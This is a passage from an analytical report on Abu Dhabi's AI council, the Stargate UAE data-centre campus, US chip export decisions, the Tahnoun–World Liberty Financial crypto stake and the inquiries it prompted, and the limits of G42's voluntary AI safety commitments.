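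Epoch AI's figures provide a partial check on these estimates. Epoch expects the first 200 megawatts to provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Divided among 100,000 chips, that is about 2.5 H100s each, which is plausible for the GB300 generation. For the full gigawatt, Epoch projects the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. That is eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, presumably because the later buildings would have newer chips. Newer chips may also draw more power each, so the estimates for 1 and 5 gigawatts are less reliable than the one for 200 megawatts.

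The July 2026 rule sets no yearly limit for the listed companies. The reported ceilings may still exist as an understanding between the two governments, but the published rule does not enforce them.

### The war and the state of the campus in late 2026

The war that began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran helped the UAE's case in Washington and endangered its data centres. BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in the operation as a reason for the July change. Tahnoun approached the White House directly soon after the war began, according to the Wall Street Journal.

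Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location, which is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

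Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, while the rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review", which does not rule out a redesign. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported that work in Abu Dhabi had continued through the war, with measures to protect the builders.

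The first phase of Stargate UAE fell behind its earlier schedule. In December 2025 its builders expected to finish in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave the completion date only as 2026. The UAE Embassy's page lists 500 megawatts for 2026, but Al Otaiba's own statement gives 200, as do nearly all other sources.

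On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed the running capacity as zero and projected 200 megawatts for early December. Its most recent satellite image was a year old, so the projection is based on the pace of construction in 2025 and is weak evidence of what was on the site. Epoch AI's median estimate for reaching the full gigawatt is January 2028.

### The arguments over the deals

Supporters in Washington mostly cite competition with China. If the Gulf builds its AI on American chips and cloud services, those may also spread to Africa and South Asia, where China offers its own. G42's removal of Huawei equipment is the best evidence that access to chips can change a company's behaviour. Sceptics can reply that the US loses some leverage once the chips are installed. That is partly true, but chips age quickly, and G42 will want the next generation too. The April 2027 deadline also gives the US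 something to withhold.

The UAE also has plenty of money, and says it will invest $1.4 trillion in the US. Brett McGurk, a former American official, argues that the US needs partners with capital and energy who will also invest in America. He now advises Cisco, one of the companies behind Stargate UAE, and the UAE Embassy features his remarks on its own page. The UAE's energy is less plentiful than this suggests, since the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

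Critics fear that China will benefit from the chips anyway. Someone could smuggle them out, or a Chinese company could rent time on them over the internet. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also objects to Tahnoun's stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company, cited reported concerns about diversion when BIS relaxed the rules. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubted that the UAE had shown it could keep a data centre secure.

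G42's main answer is a monitoring system that it calls a common operating picture. It uses cryptography to track the work on a cluster and is meant to show American officials in real time whether anyone is using the chips in breach of export rules. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, dismissed some of the criticism as "inaccurate" (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The system would address remote use better than a customs check could. But it was still a pilot, G42 runs it voluntarily, and Helberg described it as covering clusters that G42 owns and uses. The evidence that it works comes from G42 and officials who favour the deals.

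A separate objection is that the US is letting computing power move abroad. BIS answers that the UAE has committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, and American companies are to use much of the campus. Still, when chips are scarce, money for a data centre in Texas does not replace a chip that has gone to Abu Dhabi. How much this matters depends on whether American data centres are limited at the time by Nvidia's supply or by a shortage of power and buildings.

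The risk of a physical attack on the campus was easy to dismiss in 2025 but is now the hardest objection to answer. Concrete, interceptors and dispersed sites can reduce the damage, but they add cost and probably delay, and the campus was attractive partly because the Gulf seemed a safe place to build quickly.

### What the council did

The AIATC's documented role in obtaining the chips is small. When the Commerce Department announced the campus in May 2025, it quoted Tahnoun, as chairman of the council, speaking of an agreement between "our countries". An emirate's council cannot make an agreement between countries, so the title shows how the UAE wanted to present him more than who negotiated the terms.

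The council discussed the campus in October 2026, less than four weeks after Reuters reported the redesign, but Al Bayan's account doesn't mention the war or a new plan. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also includes the Crown Prince's review of Microsoft's $15.2 billion plan on its page for the council, but files it under his own news, and he could have reviewed the plan as chairman of the Executive Council.

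The two governments agreed the framework, exporters and G42 sought the approvals, and BIS granted them. There is no sign that the council applied for a licence, signed the partnership or set its safeguards. Officials are considering mountain sites in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah for the remaining data centres. Moving them there would reduce the council's formal authority over the project, because those sites are outside Abu Dhabi.

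## Who can check the council, and which safety rules apply

Most public information about the council comes from the emirate's media office and the state news agency. They have announced its creation, membership changes and the launch of MGX, and published short summaries of several meetings. Middle East AI News' *Responsible AI Foundation launched by G42 and Microsoft* (2025) also reports that the council and the two companies made a plan in September 2024 for a centre on responsible AI.

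These texts contain no budget, minutes or regulation. The March 2024 announcement had a "comprehensive global investment strategy" in its title but mostly described MGX. Fuller documents may be public elsewhere, and the founding law probably is. But readers cannot tell from the announcements alone how much the council plans to spend or whether it has met its aims. That is a serious gap for a body that, according to Middle East AI News, has "ultimate responsibility" for strategic investments in the emirate's government transformation and digital development.

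### The auditor on the council

Humaid Abushibs, president of the UAE Accountability Authority, joined the council in October 2025. An auditor on the council can ask about costs and controls before anyone spends money. But auditors normally stay out of decisions they may later have to examine, because they would then be judging their own work.

Abushibs would have this problem if his authority audits the council or the projects it promotes. It is unclear whether the authority does, since it is federal and the council belongs to the emirate. He could leave such audits to colleagues, but they would still be reporting on their own president. His membership may well make the council more careful with money, but it does not replace an outside audit with published results.

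### The conflict-of-interest argument

The overlap between the council, MGX and G42 supports an argument with four premises:

1. The council sets Abu Dhabi's priorities for AI investment.
2. Some of its members also run companies that invest the money or receive it.
3. The council's choices affect how much those companies earn.
4. Nobody independent of the members checks those choices.

If all this is true, members can steer public money towards their own companies with little risk that anyone will stop them.

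Official descriptions of the council's mandate support the claim about its priorities, and the overlap in leadership is documented. Tahnoun chairs the council, MGX and G42. Jassem Al Zaabi heads the emirate's finance department and sits on MGX's board with Peng Xiao, who runs G42. There is weaker evidence that the council's choices have made these companies richer. The council presented MGX as a national champion, with G42 as a founding partner, which surely helped both, but no known council decision awards either company a contract or money.

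The claim that nobody checks the council is the least certain, because the Ruler appoints its members and may review their work closely in private. He is also Tahnoun's brother, so his review would hardly be independent in the usual sense.

Defenders can reply that the arrangement is fast and that officials in state-led economies often sit on the boards of state companies. The council announced MGX only seven weeks after its own founding, which would have been difficult if several institutions had needed to agree. And when the emirate owns both the investor and the project, a deal between them mostly moves public money from one part of the state to another.

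This is a reasonable defence of Mubadala's role and of much of what MGX does. It works less well for G42, which has private shareholders, and for MGX's first fund, where outside investors share the profits. Members could leave the room when the council discusses their own companies without slowing it down much. The published summaries of its meetings don't mention anyone doing so.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

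The reply also omits Tahnoun's private investments. On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had backed the purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Donald Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons had launched the company in September 2024. Witkoff later became the US envoy to the Middle East. Weiss (2026) wrote in Fortune that two of Tahnoun's lieutenants signed the contract four days before Trump took office.

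The first instalment was $250 million. Of this, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026).

The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, a name shared by companies in Delaware and Abu Dhabi. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, says both were founded about a week after Witkoff visited the UAE and met Tahnoun. After the sale, AIATC member Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, the general counsel of Peng's company, G42, joined the board of World Liberty, a Trump family company. G42 was seeking American chips at the time. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

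MGX did business with World Liberty separately. In March 2025, MGX announced a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In May, World Liberty announced that MGX would pay in World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Crypto Project Gets $100 Million From UAE Based Fund* (2025) also reported that MGX used USD1 that month. A stablecoin like USD1 is a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, typically invests it in safe assets and keeps the interest while the token is in circulation.

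The $2 billion went to Binance, so World Liberty's benefit was the interest on the dollars behind the tokens. Binance's digital wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Bloomberg, as quoted by the Senate staff, estimated that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year and that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. That is a share of about 38%. Representative Ro Khanna put the family's share of World Liberty's profits at 75% in a letter published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). At that share, the family would be entitled to $60 million a year.

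Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said that MGX chose USD1 and that Binance gave World Liberty no special treatment, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). Tahnoun chairs MGX, but the emirate appears to own most of it, so Senate Banking Democrats overstate his role when they call MGX "owned and controlled" by him.

In August 2026 the Journal reported that Tahnoun and his co-investors also held 49% of the holding company through which World Liberty was seeking a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE 'spy sheikh' takes 49% stake in Trump family's bank venture* (2026). The federal bank regulator had given the planned bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

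The table compares the dates of these deals with those of the main chip decisions.

| Date | Event | Time from the campus unveiling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Tahnoun's representatives sign for 49% of World Liberty | 4 months before |
| March 2025 | MGX announces its investment in Binance | 2 months before |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty's side announces that MGX will pay in USD1 | 2 weeks before |
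| 13 May 2025 | The US withdraws the rule that capped chip exports to the UAE | 2 days before |
| 15 May 2025 | The US and UAE presidents attend the unveiling of the AI campus | – |
| 19 November 2025 | The US approves 35,000 chips for G42 | 6 months after |
| 31 January 2026 | The Journal reveals the World Liberty stake | 8 months after |
| 10 July 2026 | The US lets G42 buy chips without a licence until April 2027 | 14 months after |

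### Whether the money influenced the chip decisions

World Liberty does not dispute that the sale took place. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, said World Liberty made the deal because it was best for the company's growth, and called any link to chip policy "100% false", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). He also said Trump and Witkoff had no role in the deal. Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," and added that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

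The White House said there was no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The trust changes who makes the business decisions but doesn't by itself stop Trump from gaining when the assets rise in value. Witkoff's position is also awkward. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took no part in the negotiations over G42 but received briefings on them as envoy.

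The critics' case rests mainly on the timing and size of the payments. Khanna and the Senate staff cite no message or witness connecting the investment to a chip decision. Some circumstances do look odd. The stake stayed secret for a year, and FintecDaily notes that World Liberty reportedly had no product when the investors agreed to pay half a billion dollars for less than half of the company.

There are also other explanations for the chip decisions. The Trump administration withdrew the export cap for every country it covered, and when it approved G42's chips in November 2025, it also approved sales to a Saudi company. The UAE had offered to invest $1.4 trillion in the US, a far larger inducement than the crypto deal. The sequence of dates therefore cannot prove that the administration made the chip decisions in return for the crypto deal, though improper influence is still possible, since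 officials can have several reasons for a decision.

The US agreement on chip exports was still preliminary in May 2025, and G42's first large approval, for 35,000 chips, came six months later. Some critics overstate what the US approved. *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, refers to a May 2025 decision to approve the export of 500,000 chips.

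### The American inquiries

House Democrats began asking for information in February 2026, but as the minority party they could not force anyone to answer. Khanna requested documents from Zach Witkoff, one of World Liberty's founders, and alerted the federal prosecutor in Delaware, where one of the Aryam companies was registered. The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* made his request sound more official than it was. Kamlager-Dove asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to review the chip approvals. Gregory Meeks and 40 colleagues asked the Treasury to investigate World Liberty, according to his office's *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family's $500 Million Deal* (2026).

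In October 2026, a shareholder in Circle, which issues the competing stablecoin USDC, sued Trump, World Liberty, its holding company and Steve Witkoff on Circle's behalf. The shareholder, J. Benjamin Greenberg, argues that both UAE deals broke the constitutional ban on officials taking payments from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without Congress's consent. He wants the defendants to give up their gains, pay damages and disclose any other foreign crypto payments to Trump. World Liberty says it follows all US laws, according to Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*.

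The two deals pose different legal problems for Greenberg. The stake purchase sent money directly to Trump family entities, but the buyer was a private company, and a court would have to decide whether its link to Tahnoun means the payment came from a prince or a state. MGX is much closer to the state, but it paid Binance, and the Trump family gained only indirectly. Greenberg presumably also has to show that Circle lost business as a result.

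Democrats won control of the House on 3 November 2026. From 3 January 2027, their committees can subpoena documents and testimony. Robert Garcia, who will chair the Oversight Committee, has promised to examine the family's crypto deals, and World Liberty will probably be the first target, according to *'Lawyer up'* (Gioino, 2026).

On 18 November Garcia sent 12 notices telling people and companies to keep their records. The notice to Eric Trump, published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), covers his role at World Liberty but does not mention the UAE. *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* (Stevenson, 2026) notes that such notices do not establish misconduct. World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest in late November, according to *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

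Congress can compel World Liberty to hand over records far more easily than it can compel Tahnoun, the AIATC's chairman. Congress has no power over the council itself, which has no known part in either deal. The inquiries may still reveal more about Tahnoun's business interests than Abu Dhabi has ever published.

### Surveillance

Tahnoun is responsible for the UAE's national security and also chairs G42, a company that sells cloud computing. He could have both a reason to want people's data and authority over a company that stores it. This matters more because Abu Dhabi plans to convert its government to AI, so more of residents' dealings with the state would pass through AI systems.

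The most specific allegation, made by Senate Banking Democrats, is that Peng Xiao previously ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies had identified as "a spy tool". The UAE government allegedly used it to track users' movements and conversations. The Democrats do not name the app, but it is apparently ToTok, a messaging service that was the subject of similar press reports in 2019.

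They cite a 2023 New York Times investigation, but the intelligence behind it is secret, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. The allegation also concerns an older product and does not establish that G42's current services collect data the same way. Xiao responded soon after the Times article appeared but said he had not finished reading it, according to a Fortune headline in the staff's notes.

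G42's chip monitoring system does not address this concern, because a UAE agency could spy on residents without breaking any American export rule. Protecting residents would require limits on what the security services can take from G42, and a court or regulator able to enforce those limits against the national security adviser.

### The voluntary safety work

The council's clearest link to AI safety is the responsible-AI centre it planned with G42 and Microsoft in September 2024. The companies launched it as the Responsible AI Future Foundation in February 2025. G42 gave it the job of researching safety methods, bias and ways to explain what AI systems do, and of working on governance, including risk assessments, tools for technical audits and external ethics boards.

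Rose reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* that the foundation was to employ 15 research professors from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and write guidance for the energy, finance and health sectors. This could produce useful research, and the first hire, Laura Haaber Ihle, praised the partners' willingness to fund it.

However, the foundation is not well placed to check G42. Inception, a G42 company, leads the foundation's programmes. Microsoft owns part of G42, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a member of the council, chairs MBZUAI's board of trustees. Edelman, who joined World Liberty's board, was key to bringing the initiative together, G42's chief responsible AI officer told Rose. An external ethics board might give the foundation some distance from its founders if G42 could not choose or dismiss the board's members.

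G42 published a Frontier AI Safety Framework in the same month. Companies use such frameworks to set out which dangerous abilities they will test their most advanced models for and what they will do if they find them. G42 linked its framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made around the 2024 summit in Seoul. Rose reports that G42 promised "rigorous" standards for security, autonomy and ethics.

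The Seoul promises have no legal force, and the framework is G42's own policy. Launch coverage by Rose and Middle East AI News cites no outside assessment of the framework. A convincing assessment would need testers who have access to G42's models and are free to publish their findings. The tone at the launch was also mixed. Richard Morton, an adviser to MBZUAI's president, called AI "just a really fantastic calculator at this moment" in the same week that G42 published its plan for AI's dangers.

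The framework may also cover only a small part of the AI that runs in Abu Dhabi. G42's best-known models in early 2025 were for Arabic and Hindi. The most powerful models at the campus will probably belong to OpenAI and other American companies, which have their own safety policies.

### Binding rules

None of the announcements about the council or the foundation mentions a binding rule on advanced AI models in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's ambassador to France, Fahad Al Raqbani, said at the foundation's launch that the country had a "robust governance framework", but he names no law in the remarks Rose quotes. Middle East AI News writes that the council "drives regulation" but gives no example. A relevant rule could still exist in federal law or in the regulations of the emirate's financial centre.

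The clearest enforceable obligations come from outside Abu Dhabi. American export rules control the chips but do not test whether a model is safe. G42's agreement with Microsoft includes binding standards for responsible AI, but Microsoft is an investor in G42, and the public has no obvious way to enforce the agreement.

If Abu Dhabi wanted its own law on advanced models, the Ruler would have to issue it and choose an enforcer. The council's expertise and rank make it an obvious candidate, but its known mandate includes no enforcement powers. It would also be a poor choice while Tahnoun chairs both the council and G42. An enforcer would need its own staff, access to the models and the authority to stop G42 from releasing them.
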